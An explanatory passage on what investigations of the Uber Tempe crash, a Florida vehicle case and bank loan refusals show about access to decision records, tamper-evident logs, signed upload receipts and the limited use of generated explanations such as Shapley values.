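Control of access to records caused problems in every case except Uber's. Missing information mattered in Florida only because the car had deleted its copy, and in San Francisco the missing field concerned what people had watched, not what the car had done. Recording more sensor data would therefore address a smaller problem than control of access.

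No investigator in these cases proved that anyone had altered a stored log, so tamper-evident storage would have changed little. But the cases are weak evidence that tampering is rare, because someone who successfully edits an unprotected log leaves nothing for an investigator to find.

If the car in the Florida case had kept a signed receipt for each file it uploaded, as in Beshane's prototype, the plaintiffs could have shown at once that the crash file had existed. The bank could do the same by giving each refused applicant the number of the decision record along with the reasons. The applicant could then ask for the record by number, and the bank could not plausibly claim that the record never existed.

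The vehicle investigations also relied very little on explanations generated by the systems. In Tempe, investigators worked from labels, positions, video and a description of the software's design. A stored Shapley value for each label might have shown which sensor readings led to "bicycle", but it would not have revealed the fault in the ordinary code around the model that made the software ignore earlier positions whenever the label changed.

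### The cases nobody investigates

All of these inquiries began with a death, an injury or a public complaint, so they over-represent failures that are easy to see. An applicant whom a bank refused because of a misread contract, for example, may never suspect an error. They probably also under-represent cases with almost no surviving evidence, because an investigator who finds no log has little to publish.

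Uber's earlier incidents show how much safety information can stay hidden. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the NTSB learned of 37 other crashes and incidents involving the company's test vehicles in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018. Most were minor collisions in which another car rear-ended Uber's, but in one a test car hit a post in a bicycle lane, and in another the operator had to take control to avoid a head-on collision. Arizona's agencies told investigators they had collected no safety data from self-driving companies.
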